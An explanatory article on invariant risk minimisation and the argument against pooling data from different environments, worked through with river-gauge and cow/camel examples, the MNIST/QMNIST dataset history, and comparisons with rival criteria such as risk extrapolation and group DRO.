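# Invariant risk minimisation and the case against shuffling data from different environments

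## Why a model that fits its training data can fail elsewhere

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is a method for training machine-learning models on data from several sources, intended to keep their predictions accurate on data from a new source. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues proposed it in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019). They promised that comparing the training sources would separate the correlations that last from those that do not, and that a model built on the lasting ones would predict well under conditions outside the range of its training data.

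### Learning as loss minimisation

In supervised learning one starts with a collection of examples, each an input x (say, a photograph) with its label y (say, "cow"), and looks for a function f that gives the right label for inputs outside the collection. A loss function ℓ(f(x), y) puts a number on how wrong each prediction is. For a numerical label the usual choice is the squared difference between prediction and truth. The risk of f is its expected loss over everything the source of the data could produce:

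R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

Nobody can compute this quantity, since nobody holds the full distribution of inputs and labels. Training works with a stand-in, the average loss on the n examples at hand:

(1/n) · [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) means choosing the f that minimises this average. *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory* (Vapnik, 1991) presented it as one of two general principles for estimating a function from data, and it remains the default. When the examples come from several sources, ordinary ERM pools them and drops the record of which source each example came from.

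The stand-in is a good one if training and test examples are drawn independently from the same distribution, a condition known as i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed). Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021) note in *Towards Causal Representation Learning* that, given enough such data and under suitable conditions, some algorithms provably converge to the lowest achievable risk. They add that practitioners often overlook how much of machine learning's success depends on this condition, which the designers of a benchmark can guarantee.

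A research team rarely has a second, separately collected dataset to test on, so it shuffles its examples and holds some back for testing. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, identify this random split as the step that makes the test set identically distributed with the training set. Suppose a dataset contains photographs from ten farms. After a random split, each farm supplies roughly the same share of the training set as of the test set, so the test score measures accuracy on further photographs from those ten farms, in those proportions. The score gives no information about accuracy on photographs from an eleventh farm.

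*We Need to Talk About Random Splits* (Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues, 2020) argued that random splits of language data lead to overly optimistic estimates of model performance. The paper also tested splits designed to be hard, such as training on short sentences and testing on long ones. Even the worst of these often underestimated the error on newly collected text of the same general kind. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026), a review, still lists optimistic random splits among the open problems, but adds that the right split depends on the purpose of the evaluation. There is no reason to avoid a random split if the model will only be used on the same kind of data it was trained on.

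### Cows, camels and spurious correlations

In the standard thought experiment, a team labels photographs of cows and camels and trains a neural network on them. Most of the cows stand in green pastures and most of the camels in deserts. The network reaches a low training error but misclassifies clear pictures of cows on sandy beaches. Arjovsky and colleagues explain that the network had minimised its training error by classifying green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels.

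The link between a green background and the label "cow" is a spurious correlation, a relation between a feature and the label that holds in the training data but that we do not expect to hold elsewhere. This expectation is about future use, and no statistic of a single dataset can supply it. *Learning Representations using Causal Invariance*, a set of lecture slides by Bottou, describes a system for recognising the action "giving a phone call" in still images. The system flagged people who were merely standing near a phone. In a typical image collection such people usually are making a call, so Bottou calls the prediction "statistically correct" and "also missing the point".

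The cow example has an empirical precedent. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) ran photographs of cows through a commercial recognition service. The service labelled a cow on an alpine pasture "cow" with 0.99 confidence. Its top five labels for a cow on a beach included water, beach and seashore, but no animal.

Three photographs are weak evidence, but the main part of the study was a controlled test using camera traps, fixed cameras that are triggered by passing animals. The study trained an image classifier on pictures from some locations in the American Southwest, then tested it on pictures from those locations and from new ones in the same region, with the same kinds of animals. The error was 19.06% at the familiar locations and 41.04% at the new ones. Cropping each picture to the animal reduced the errors to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the error at new locations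 was still more than twice as high. Because cropping removes most of the background, this suggests that something else, perhaps lighting or camera angle, also differs between locations.

Those figures come from 2018 networks. *WildIng* (Santamaria, Isaza and Giraldo, 2026) reports results for newer models on a filtered version of the same pictures. The best of them, WildCLIP, a vision-language model adapted to wildlife photographs, was 91.70% accurate at familiar locations and 84.47% accurate at new ones. Its error rate still nearly doubled, from 8.3% to 15.5%, although its accuracy at new locations is much more usable than that of the 2018 networks. Another model in the study, trained on the African data, fell much further, from 84.77% accuracy on African test pictures to 16.17% on American ones. However, the list of species changed along with the location, so this drop provides little evidence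 about the effect of backgrounds alone.

A spurious background may not explain every drop in accuracy. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) examines a benchmark of animals in common and uncommon surroundings, and argues that reliance on background cues cannot by itself account for the gaps that earlier work reported. Some pictures are probably just harder to classify. The mechanism in the thought experiment does occur, but how much of a given failure it explains is a separate empirical question.

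### Environments and the worst-case risk

To reason about "elsewhere" one needs a name for the places. An environment e is a source or circumstance of data collection, such as a location, a period, a hospital or a writer, with its own joint distribution of inputs and labels. The risk of a predictor in that environment is its expected loss there:

R_e(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], with X and Y drawn from environment e

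The training data cover a few environments. The predictor will have to work in a larger set, which contains the training environments and also others, many of them hypothetical. Out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation is accurate prediction on data whose distribution differs from that of the training data, and Arjovsky and colleagues measure it by the highest risk anywhere in the larger set:

R_OOD(f) = max over e of R_e(f)

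Ordinary risk is an average, but here we take the maximum over environments because an average can hide a very high error in one of them. A classifier that errs on 5% of pictures at nineteen sites and on 90% at the twentieth has an average error of only 9.25%. Arjovsky (2019), whose doctoral thesis *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* extends the joint paper, adds two practical reasons. Averaging over environments requires knowing how probable each one is, and what we know about future conditions seldom takes the form of a probability distribution. Even with such a distribution, the integrals needed to compute the average would often be intractable.

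He concedes that the maximum also has drawbacks, because some environments are noisier than others. If half the labels at one hospital are wrong, no predictor does well there, and that hospital sets the maximum. Two predictors may then tie on the measure even though one is much better everywhere else. Pooling can also be the right policy. Arjovsky judges ERM to be essentially the best available method if future environments are random draws from the same population as the training environments, the goal is good average performance, and nothing further is known about the problem. An argument for another method therefore has to reject at least one of these conditions.

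The maximum also depends on which environments the set includes. If the set is unrestricted, every predictor will fail in some environment. We therefore need a description of how environments may differ, and *Invariant Risk Minimization* takes its description from the theory of causation.

### A model with three variables

A structural equation model is a set of equations, one per variable, giving each variable as a function of its direct causes and some random noise. One can run the equations from top to bottom like lines of code, and each run produces one example. Arjovsky uses this one:

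X₁ = noise

Y = X₁ + noise

X₂ = β · Y + noise

Each noise term is an independent Gaussian variable with mean 0 and variance 1. X₁ can stand for rainfall, Y for the height of a river and X₂ for the reading on a gauge. Rain raises the river, and the river moves the gauge. The scale of the gauge, β, varies from place to place. It is negative if the gauge measures the distance from a bridge down to the water, because that distance shrinks as the river rises. The task is to predict Y from X₁ and X₂.

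An intervention replaces one or more of the equations. If somebody jams the gauge at zero, the third equation becomes X₂ = 0, and the river does not change. Fitting a gauge with a different scale changes only β. Each intervention produces a new distribution of the three variables, and so a new environment. If the link from rain to river could change without limit, no past data would help, so Arjovsky and colleagues allow only interventions that preserve the expected value of Y given its direct causes and keep its noise within a finite range.

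The model is trained on two environments, with β = 10 and β = 20. In both, the gauge predicts the river far better than the rain does. With equal amounts of data from each, ERM with squared loss gives the prediction 0.185·X₁ + 0.054·X₂. The table compares its expected squared error with that of the rule "predict X₁".

| β in the environment | Error of "predict X₁" | Error of the pooled ERM fit |
|---|---|---|
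| 10 (training) | 1.00 | 0.29 |
| 20 (training) | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.67 |
| −10 | 1.00 | 4.23 |
| −200 | 1.00 | 277 |

The pooled fit performs by far the best on the training environments, and a random split would confirm this. But its error grows without bound as β moves away from the training values. If β can take any value, "predict X₁" is the only linear rule with a finite R_OOD, and it also predicts Y from its cause. A forecaster who knew that every future gauge would have a scale between 10 and 20 should still use the gauge, because the case against X₂ depends on the range of environments the model must handle.

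The two training environments do contain evidence that the model may fail elsewhere. The best multiplier for predicting Y from X₁ alone is 1 in both, while for X₂ alone it is about 0.10 in the first and 0.05 in the second. IRM relies on such differences, which are visible only if the two datasets are kept separate.

### Three ways for data to change

Distributions can differ in several ways, and IRM addresses one of them. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) and *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) set out the usual classification of these differences.

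In covariate shift, the inputs change but the probability of each label given the input does not. Schölkopf and colleagues give the example of altitude and average temperature at weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. The two countries have different mixes of altitudes, but a given altitude implies nearly the same temperature in both because the physics is the same.

In label shift, the frequencies of the labels change, but the inputs for each label still look the same as before. For example, pneumonia may be twice as common at one hospital as at another, while infected lungs look alike on X-rays from both.

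In concept shift, the probability of a label given the input changes. The strict definition in the 2025 paper also requires the distribution of inputs to stay fixed. The gauge example does not meet that requirement, since a new β also changes the spread of X₂, but it has the essential feature because the same rainfall and the same reading imply a different river height when the scale changes.

For IRM, the important change is in the relation between a feature and the label, and here the cows differ from the gauges. The probability of "cow" given a green background changes from country to country, but the probability of "cow" given the whole photograph hardly changes, because the animal is visible. Judged by whole images, the cow problem is therefore a covariate shift. Arjovsky concludes that with unlimited data from even a single environment, if varied enough, ERM would rely on the animal's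 shape, which always matches the label, rather than the background, which matches it perhaps 90% of the time. The failure on the beach comes from limited data and from networks with more adjustable parameters than training examples. With the gauges, unlimited data from the two training environments would leave the pooled fit exactly as bad as the table shows.

Geirhos and colleagues describe a medical case in which one kind of change turned into another. A classifier trained to detect pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital system almost perfectly, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and it combined this with how common pneumonia was at each hospital. Within any one hospital the token was useless for prediction, since every scan had the same kind. It became predictive only when scans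 from several hospitals were pooled in one training set, because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others.

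## The argument that data should not be shuffled

A team that kept the X-rays sorted by hospital could have seen that the metal token did not indicate pneumonia. Bottou argues more generally against discarding the record of which environment each example came from, and IRM is an attempt to use that record.

### A slogan and its history

*Learning Representation with Causal Invariance* (Bottou, 2019) summarised a keynote Bottou gave that May at the International Conference on Learning Representations. He asked whether a learner with several datasets on the same concept, each biased in its own way, could learn what they have in common and ignore the rest. MIT Technology Review's *Deep learning could reveal why the world works the way it does* reported his advice that researchers should keep data from different times, places or experimental conditions separate, since merging them loses information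 about context. The joint paper followed in July, and Bottou gave the talk again at the Institute for Advanced Study in October.

In his slides, Bottou writes, "Nature does not shuffle the data. We do!" He explains that people collect data at different times and places and with different biases, then shuffle (that is, pool) the records and "pretend that they are independent and identically distributed". He says this loses information, and in his list of main points the slogan ends with "We shouldn't" instead of "We do!"

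Bottou thinks the problem grew because datasets became larger. In the 1990s, he recalls, teams curated their training sets to cover all the cases of interest, as they did for the machines that read handwritten cheques. By the 2010s datasets were too big to curate this carefully, and learning algorithms relied on whatever biases the collection process had left in them.

The introduction to *Invariant Risk Minimization* is more measured than the slogan. Arjovsky and colleagues grant that shuffling serves to bring the training and test distributions closer together, but they object because it also destroys information about how the distribution changes from one source to another. They hold that this information is what separates spurious properties from stable ones. Their example is MNIST, a set of 70,000 small images of handwritten digits that has been a standard benchmark since the 1990s.

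### How NIST's digits became MNIST

In the late 1980s the US Census Bureau asked the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) for data to compare programs that read handwriting. According to *Realistic Handwritten Multi-Digit Writer (MDW) Number Recognition Challenges* (Wagstaff, 2025), NIST gave thousands of Census field employees a form with room for 130 digits, thirteen of each. It also collected samples from 500 high-school students in Maryland, as a challenging test on a new population. In the first evaluation, of 46 classifiers from 26 organisations, the students' digits were significantly harder to recognise than the employees'. The two sets of digits differed in more than handwriting, because NIST had also used different methods to cut them out of the forms.

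NIST's split, with employees' digits for training and students' digits for testing, was thus an out-of-distribution test. *The MNIST Database of Handwritten Digits*, the description that accompanies the dataset, states that sensible conclusions from a learning experiment should not depend on which part of a collection is used for training and which for testing. The makers of MNIST therefore mixed the two groups, taking 30,000 digits from each for the training set and 5,000 from each for the public test set.

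Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case*, quote the original MNIST recipe, which sent the digits of 250 students to the training set and those of the other 250 to the test set. Wagstaff confirms that no writer has digits in both. A random split of the individual digits would have been a weaker test. An MNIST test score therefore measures accuracy on new writers, but only those from the same half-and-half blend of students and employees.

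MNIST omitted the record of who wrote which digit, and the exact steps used to construct the dataset were later lost. Yadav and Bottou recovered the record by writing their own version of the image processing, running it on NIST's originals and looking for the closest match to each MNIST digit. They then refined the processing until even the grey pixels along the edges of the strokes matched. The resulting dataset, QMNIST, gives the writer and the group for every digit. The recovery was possible only because NIST's originals still existed, with their labels.

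With the record restored, Yadav and Bottou found that the first 5,001 images of the MNIST test set came from students and the remaining 4,999 from only 48 Census employees. The employees' images are so clean that they contribute little to the total error. A pooled error rate on MNIST hides this difference and mostly measures how well a classifier reads the students' handwriting.

Few people missed the record while it was gone. *EMNIST* (2017), which extended MNIST to handwritten letters, notes that NIST's own release includes a version sorted by author. It describes this version as useful for identifying writers but of little benefit for classification, since each author's folder contains digits of several classes. This is the usual view, and it is reasonable if the only use of a grouping is to help predict the label directly. Bottou proposes using the grouping to decide which other features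 to trust.

MNIST is a good example of shuffling data from different environments, but weak evidence that shuffling does harm. Arjovsky and colleagues report no experiment in which a classifier is worse at recognising new writers' digits because its training set mixed digits from different writers. Wagstaff lists as an open question whether some writers have more difficult handwriting than others.

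### Four premises

Written out step by step, the argument runs as follows:

1. Data come from circumstances with different distributions.
2. Pooling destroys the record of those differences.
3. Those differences show which correlations are stable.
4. A correlation that has been stable across past environments will hold in new ones.

Anyone who wants accurate predictions in new environments should therefore keep the data from different environments apart.

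Bottou's slides motivate the third premise with a puzzle. Apart from substantive knowledge of the subject, our reason to expect a spurious correlation to fail in the future is that it did not always hold in the past. But we found the correlation in past data, so how can the same data also give us reason to doubt it?

It can do so if the correlation is present throughout the record but stronger in some parts than in others. Bottou again uses the example of recognising phone calls. Films share the bias of still photographs, but they also contain frames from just before and just after the call, in which the person is near the phone and not talking. Nearness to a phone therefore predicts a call in both collections, but less well in the films. Comparing the two collections reveals this difference, whereas merging them leaves a single correlation of intermediate strength.

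### Two worlds with the same pool

The claim that pooling destroys the record can be proved for a small case. The example below is invented except for the rates of 80% and 90%, which come from Arjovsky and colleagues' discussion of cows.

Half of the pictures show cows and half show camels. A program extracts two features from each picture, the animal's shape (cow-like or camel-like) and the background (green or beige). A feature "matches" if it points to the correct label. Each picture in the pool is equally likely to come from either of two environments. Within each environment, the two features match independently, and each matches as often for cows as for camels.

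In World A, shape matches 85% of the time in both environments, while background matches 80% of the time in the first and 90% in the second. World B has the same rates with the two features swapped, so background is the stable one.

| Share of pictures in which | World A, env. 1 | World A, env. 2 | World B, env. 1 | World B, env. 2 | Pool, in either world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| shape matches | 85% | 85% | 80% | 90% | 85% |
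| background matches | 80% | 90% | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| both match | 68% | 76.5% | 68% | 76.5% | 72.25% |
| only shape matches | 17% | 8.5% | 12% | 13.5% | 12.75% |
| only background matches | 12% | 13.5% | 17% | 8.5% | 12.75% |
| neither matches | 3% | 1.5% | 3% | 1.5% | 2.25% |

The last column is the same for both worlds. In World A, for example, both features match in 0.85 × 0.80 = 68% of the pictures from the first environment and in 0.85 × 0.90 = 76.5% of those from the second, and the average is 72.25%. The calculation for World B uses the same numbers in a different order. Since the labels are balanced, the last four rows determine the whole joint distribution of label, shape and background. The pooled data therefore have the same distribution in both worlds, so no algorithm can use them to work out which world they came from, however many pictures there are.

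On the pool, and on a test set held out from it at random, the rules "follow the shape" and "follow the background" are both 85% accurate, and no other rule does better. Their accuracy differs in a third environment, where the unstable feature matches the label only 10% of the time. In World A, the shape rule is still 85% accurate in this environment, and the background rule is 10% accurate. In World B, these figures are reversed. A learner that guesses at random whenever the features disagree is 47.5% accurate in the third environment of either world.

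If the data stay separate, modest samples are enough to identify the world from the first two rows of the table. With 1,000 pictures from each environment, the standard error of the difference between match rates of 80% and 90% is about 1.6 percentage points, so a true gap of 10 points would be clear.

The example assumes that the steady feature will stay at 85% in the third environment. The separate data do not show this, so in practice the argument has to rely on the fourth premise for it.

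### Where the premises hold

It is hard to dispute that circumstances differ. In the dialogue that closes the 2019 paper, one character recalls hearing a Professor Ghahramani call the i.i.d. assumption "the big lie in machine learning". But a difference between environments does not always affect the relation that a model has to learn. Bottou himself points out that pooling is harmless in a large class of problems, those in which people assign the labels by looking at the image. He distinguishes these labels, such as an annotator's verdict on whether a

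 photograph shows a person making a call, from labels that exist before the image, such as whether the person was in fact making one. Dataset builders often employ several annotators to make the verdict as close as possible to a fixed function of the image.

If a single function of the input gives the correct label in every environment, and the model is flexible enough to represent it, training on the merged data will find that function given unlimited data. Bottou adds that this holds only for the kinds of input that the training environments cover. There is then no need to search for invariance separately, and he calls the idea of an invariant representation "vacuous" in this case, because every representation that keeps the needed information qualifies. The original cow problem is an example, since the animal's shape always matches the label. The argument for keeping environments separate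 is strongest when the stable features predict the label imperfectly, as they do when the input is an X-ray and the label is a biopsy result.

The premise that pooling destroys the record holds in full only if the inputs do not reveal which environment they came from. If every picture from the second environment in World A carried a date stamp, anybody who noticed the stamp could sort the pool back into its two parts, and nothing would be lost. Handwriting is an intermediate case, since a person's style partly identifies the writer. A later section discusses how far one can recover environments from pooled data without such a stamp.

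Ordinary ERM, however, would use the stamp to decide which feature to follow. In this version of World A, the best rule for the pool follows the shape in pictures without a stamp and the background in pictures with one. It is 85% accurate in the first environment and 90% in the second, or 87.5% overall, compared with 85% for the shape rule. If the pictures in the third environment are also stamped, the same rule is 10% accurate there. The information about the source survived pooling, but the learner used it to exploit the unstable feature more efficiently. The network that recognised hospitals by their metal tokens did something similar.

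Sometimes the user wants such exploitation. In Wagstaff's example, the last digit of a five-digit number is ambiguous, but there is a clear 9 in the middle of the number. A reader who knows that the same person wrote both digits can see that they look different and infer that the last one is less likely to be a 9. It is labelled 5. Wagstaff used the writer records in QMNIST to build test sets of postcodes, cheque amounts and clock times, with each number made up of one writer's digits. This was impossible with MNIST, which lacks those records. The classifiers in the paper's postcode test still read each digit in isolation, so the test does not show whether knowing the writer helps. Still, the example gives another reason to keep writer records, since they are useful for adapting to differences between writers as well as for finding what writers share.

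Random splits are still useful for testing a model on the same mixture it was trained on, and the makers of MNIST had a legitimate reason to want comparable training and test sets. A mixed dataset can also record the source of each example. QMNIST contains the same mixture as MNIST, with a column for the writer. Bottou's objection does not apply to a dataset with such a column, because anyone can sort the data by source or ignore the column and pool everything.

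A team that keeps its data labelled by source can also pool it at any time, but usually cannot separate the sources again once the labels are gone. This is a good reason to keep the labels, even for somebody who doubts that invariance will help. Using them well is harder. Arjovsky and colleagues concede on their page for the paper that making the idea work at scale "remains a thorny problem", though they think it is too early to give up.

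### From past stability to future stability

The fourth premise is an inductive assumption, and no amount of data from past environments can prove it. It could fail if, for example, photographers in both countries happened to find 85% of their cows on grass. The correlation between cows and grass would then be constant across the two countries, just like the correlation between cows and their shape, and a learner that relies on whatever stayed constant would rely on the grass. Comparing two environments exposes only the correlations that differ between them. Splitting one shuffled dataset into random halves exposes none, as Arjovsky and colleagues point out, because both halves follow the same distribution.

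They defend the assumption by analogy with physics. If a falling apple and the orbiting planets obey the same equations, those equations probably describe something general and will hold well beyond the cases examined so far. The analogy is strong because apples and planets are so different. Agreement between two pastures in neighbouring valleys would be much weaker evidence. According to MIT Technology Review's account of the keynote, the correlations that survive should match the true invariant properties, provided the datasets come from a well-chosen and full range of contexts.

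The paper claims only that correlations which are stable across the training environments should also hold in new ones "under conditions that we will study". In the river model, it assumes this premise by limiting which interventions are allowed. Whether a real problem meets those limits depends on the subject matter, and a later section covers cases in which the relation that stayed stable is the wrong one to use.

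The case for pooling also assumes that future data will resemble the pool. In World A, this means that future backgrounds will match about 85% of the time. A user who can be sure of that does not need the fourth premise. But if the classifier will be used in an unknown third country, the user cannot be sure, and has to choose between assuming that the new data will resemble the mixture and assuming that it will share what the past environments had in common.

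### Shuffling the order of training

"Shuffling" has a second meaning in machine learning, which Bottou's slogan is not about. Neural networks learn by stochastic gradient descent, which takes a small batch of examples (a minibatch), adjusts the model's parameters slightly to reduce the loss on that batch, and moves on to the next. Practitioners usually put the examples in random order first. *SGD tricks*, a set of university course slides, recommends this.

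Shuffling is meant to make optimisation efficient. If the examples arrive sorted, each batch is a poor sample of the whole, and the parameters drift towards whatever the examples in the current batch have in common. In standard theory, when the algorithm draws each example at random from the full set, the remaining error shrinks no faster than 1/t, where t is the number of steps. Bottou himself reported a rate close to 1/t² when he reshuffled the data before each pass and then went through them in sequence, in *Curiously fast convergence of some stochastic gradient descent algorithms*, an empirical note for a 2009 conference. At that rate, ten times as many steps would reduce the error by a factor of about 100 instead of 10.

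MNIST itself needs this kind of shuffling. Yadav and Bottou found that most of the training file alternates between students' digits, in random order, and employees' digits, in NIST's original order, which goes one writer at a time. About half of the images in a typical minibatch of consecutive examples are therefore likely to come from a single writer, so they recommend shuffling the training set before assembling the minibatches. Bottou gave this advice in 2019, the same year he used MNIST as a warning against shuffling. The two positions are consistent because the training order can be randomised without deleting the column that names the source.

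IRM's implementation keeps the environments apart so that it can compute a separate loss for each, but it draws random minibatches within every environment. The argument against pooling the environments does not support training on them one after another, which is a different proposal with its own problems.

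## What is supposed to stay the same across environments

A team that keeps data from different environments separate still has to decide what to compare between them. With two hospitals, it could check whether the inputs look alike, whether a predictor makes equally large errors, or whether a given sign on an X-ray indicates pneumonia with the same probability. A feature can pass one of these checks and fail the others. IRM uses the third, which compares what a feature indicates about the label.

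### The definition

Arjovsky and colleagues split a predictor into a representation Φ, which turns the input x into features Φ(x), and a function w, which turns those features into a prediction. For example, Φ might reduce a photograph to the outline of the animal, and w might turn the outline into the probability that the animal is a cow. Φ elicits an invariant predictor if a single w is optimal in every environment, meaning that no other function of the same features has a lower risk in any of them.

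With squared loss, the best prediction from a set of features is the average label among the examples that share those features. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, it is the frequency of each class among them. A single w can therefore be optimal in two environments e and e′ only if these averages agree:

E[Y_e | Φ(X_e) = h] = E[Y_e′ | Φ(X_e′) = h]

This has to hold for every feature value h that occurs in both environments. It constrains only the average label, so numerical labels may vary more around that average in one environment than in another.

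The condition covers only feature values that occur in both environments, so a representation that reveals the environment can satisfy the definition on the training data and still fail elsewhere. In the version of World A with date stamps, if Φ keeps the shape, the background and the stamp, no feature value occurs in both environments, leaving nothing to compare, and the condition holds automatically. The corresponding w is the rule that failed on stamped pictures from the third environment.

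A representation that discards all information about the input can also satisfy the invariance condition. If Φ(x) is the same for every input, the condition only requires the average label to be equal across environments. Invariance is therefore useful only with low error, so IRM minimises total training loss among invariant predictors.

### An example with varying noise

Example 1 in *Invariant Risk Minimization* is a variant of the river model:

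X₁ = noise with variance σ²

Y = X₁ + noise with variance σ²

X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1

The gauge X₂ now has the same scale everywhere. Places differ in how much the rainfall X₁ varies and how closely the river Y follows it. The training environments have σ² = 10 and σ² = 20.

With unlimited data, a regression on both inputs gives the prediction 0.091·X₁ + 0.909·X₂ in the first environment and 0.048·X₁ + 0.952·X₂ in the second. The coefficients are 1/(σ² + 1) and σ²/(σ² + 1). They depend on σ² because the rainfall, X₁, estimates the river's height with error variance σ², the gauge, X₂, estimates it with error variance 1, and the best combination gives more weight to the more precise estimate. A regression on X₂ alone also gives different coefficients, 0.952 and 0.976, but a regression on X₁ alone gives 1 in both environments. X₁ and its rescaled versions are the only linear combinations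 of the two inputs that help to predict Y and have the same coefficient in both environments.

Using only X₁ gives larger errors on the training data. Its expected squared error is 10 in the first environment and 20 in the second, compared with 0.91 and 0.95 for the regressions on both inputs. Its advantage appears in other environments. ERM on a pool of equal amounts of data from the two training environments gives 0.0625·X₁ + 0.9375·X₂. In an environment with σ² = 0.1, this pooled rule has an error of 0.88, compared with 0.1 for "predict X₁". If a fault fixes the gauge at one million, a case the paper allows, the pooled rule predicts a height of more than 900,000.

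### Four rival criteria

Other methods also look for something that stays the same across environments, but they compare different quantities. The table gives these quantities for X₁ and X₂ in Example 1.

| Quantity compared | X₁, σ² = 10 | X₁, σ² = 20 | X₂, σ² = 10 | X₂, σ² = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient for predicting Y (IRM) | 1 | 1 | 0.952 | 0.976 |
| Variance of the feature | 10 | 20 | 21 | 41 |
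| Variance of the feature, given Y | 5 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Variance of the residual | 10 | 20 | 0.952 | 0.976 |
| Error of predicting that Y equals the feature | 10 | 20 | 1 | 1 |

X₁ passes only IRM's criterion, while X₂ passes two of the others. The example is a hard test for the other criteria because it was designed to vary the noise in Y, a change that IRM's definition ignores.

**Equal distribution of features.** Domain-adversarial training uses two networks. One predicts the environment from the features, and the other learns features that make this prediction difficult. If the second network succeeds fully, Φ(X) has the same distribution in every environment. Arjovsky notes that this works in the original river model because only the scale of the gauge varies, not the distribution of rainfall. In Example 1, the distribution of rainfall varies as well, and the only linear feature with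 the same distribution in every environment is a constant. A nonlinear feature can meet this requirement and still be misleading. For example, the sign of X₁ is positive half the time in both environments, but the average of Y when it is positive is about 2.5 in one and 3.6 in the other.

Bottou points out that the predictions must then also have the same distribution everywhere, even if the labels do not. Suppose half of the labels are positive in one environment and 90% are positive in another. A classifier that predicts "positive" half the time in both must be wrong on at least 40% of the examples in the second, so its accuracy there is at most 60%. Arjovsky and colleagues use the same example and give the accuracy limit as 20%, which appears to be a mistake, but their objection still holds.

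**Equal distribution of features given the label.** Conditional versions of the method match the distribution of features separately for each label, for instance matching cows in one country with cows in another. In Example 1, this criterion selects the wrong variable, the gauge reading, because its distribution at any river height is the same in both environments, while the distribution of rainfall is not.

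Unlike IRM's criterion, this one suits label shift. Suppose a sign appears on the X-rays of 80% of infected patients and 10% of healthy ones at every hospital. At a hospital where 10% of patients are infected, a patient with the sign has a 47% chance of being infected. Where 20% are infected, the chance is 67%. IRM's definition would reject the sign because this probability changes between hospitals, but conditional matching would keep it.

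**Equal distribution of residuals.** Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2016) introduced invariant causal prediction, which Arjovsky describes as the main inspiration for his work. The method fits regressions on subsets of the input variables in each environment and looks for subsets whose residuals (label minus prediction) have the same distribution everywhere. It assumes that the equation for Y, including its noise, is the same in every environment. The original river model meets this assumption, so rainfall passes and every subset that contains the gauge fails. Example 1 violates it, and the residuals from X₁ have variances of 10 and 20. The residuals from both inputs together have variances of 0.91 and 0.95, a difference that a statistical test on a modest sample could easily miss.

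Arjovsky also objects that the number of subsets doubles with each added variable, so 30 variables already give more than a billion. He adds that strict tests of the residuals tend to reject every useful predictor when the model is even slightly wrong. His main objection is that an object can appear anywhere in an image, so no fixed subset of pixels can have a stable relation to the label. IRM replaces the search over subsets with a learned representation Φ.

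**Equal risks.** Krueger and colleagues proposed risk extrapolation, which in its simplest form penalises the variance of the risks across the training environments. In Example 1, the only linear combination of the inputs with the same risk in both environments is "predict X₂", with an error of 1, so requiring equal risks makes the predictor rely entirely on the gauge.

Even when the noise doesn't vary, a rule that depends heavily on the gauge can have the same error in both environments. In the original river model, with gauge scales of 10 and 20, "predict X₁" has an error of 1.00 in both environments, but the rule 0.2·X₁ + 0.06·X₂ has an error of 0.20 in both. Data from a gauge with a third scale would rule out the second rule, because only rules that ignore the gauge have the same error at three different scales.

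### Robust optimisation

Robust optimisation looks for no constant relation. It minimises the worst loss over the training environments:

R_rob(f) = max over training environments e of [R_e(f) − r_e]

The baseline r_e is a constant that the user can set higher for noisy environments so that they do not dominate the maximum. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) applies the same idea to groups within the data, which may be environments or finer divisions such as "cows on grass" and "cows on sand".

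The formula for robust optimisation resembles the worst-case risk R_OOD, but its maximum covers only the training environments. A predictor that is robust across those environments may be far from robust across the larger set that R_OOD covers, so Arjovsky distinguishes robustness as a goal from robust optimisation as a method.

Proposition 2 in the joint paper states that, under regularity conditions, the method's solution is a stationary point of a weighted average of the training risks, with no negative weights. The gradient is zero at a stationary point, so small changes to the predictor leave the average unchanged to first order. To prove this, one rewrites the problem as finding the smallest number M such that R_e(f) − r_e ≤ M in every training environment. Constrained optimisation theory then attaches a multiplier λ_e ≥ 0 to each constraint and requires the gradient of Σ λ_e R_e(f)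 to be zero at the solution. These multipliers are the weights, and they sum to 1. In Bottou's words, the method "means mixing the environments with the correct proportions".

In Example 1, the risk of the rule a·X₁ + b·X₂ is

R_e = σ² · [(1 − a − b)² + (1 − b)²] + b²

Since σ² enters each risk only as a multiplier, a weighted average of the two risks equals the risk in a single environment with the averaged σ². If neither weight is negative, this average lies between 10 and 20 and the best coefficient for the gauge lies between 0.909 and 0.952, so no choice of baselines leads to "predict X₁". With baselines of zero, the noisier environment always has the higher risk, so the solution is that environment's own regression, which has a coefficient of 0.952 on the gauge. Setting each baseline to the variance of Y in that environment, another option the paper mentions, moves the solution to the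 other end of the range, 0.909.

Finer groups can change this result. Suppose the team labels the background of every picture in World A and uses the four combinations of animal and background as groups. The shape rule errs on 15% of each group. The background rule errs on every cow in front of beige and every camel in front of green, so minimising the worst group's loss rules it out. Proposition 2 still applies, but the mixtures now include one in which the background carries no information about the animal. This approach requires the team to know the spurious feature in advance and record it for every example.

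### Mixtures with negative weights

Bottou describes robust optimisation as interpolation and uses search queries to show why it may not be enough. In his example, a team trains a query classifier on four days of data and treats each day as an environment. Over the four days, some queries, such as "back to school", become less popular and others more popular, while "orange juice" stays level.

Suppose that the share of "back to school" falls from 5% on the first day to 4%, 3% and 2% on the next three. Any mixture of these days with positive weights has a share between 2% and 5%. If the trend continues, the share on the fifth day will be 1%. The fifth day is then a mixture with a weight of 2 on the fourth day and −1 on the third (2 × 2% − 3% = 1%).

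The third environment of World A is also such a mixture, with weights 8 and −7. These weights give the background's match rate, 8 × 80% − 7 × 90% = 10%, and every other frequency in the third environment, including the shape's 85%.

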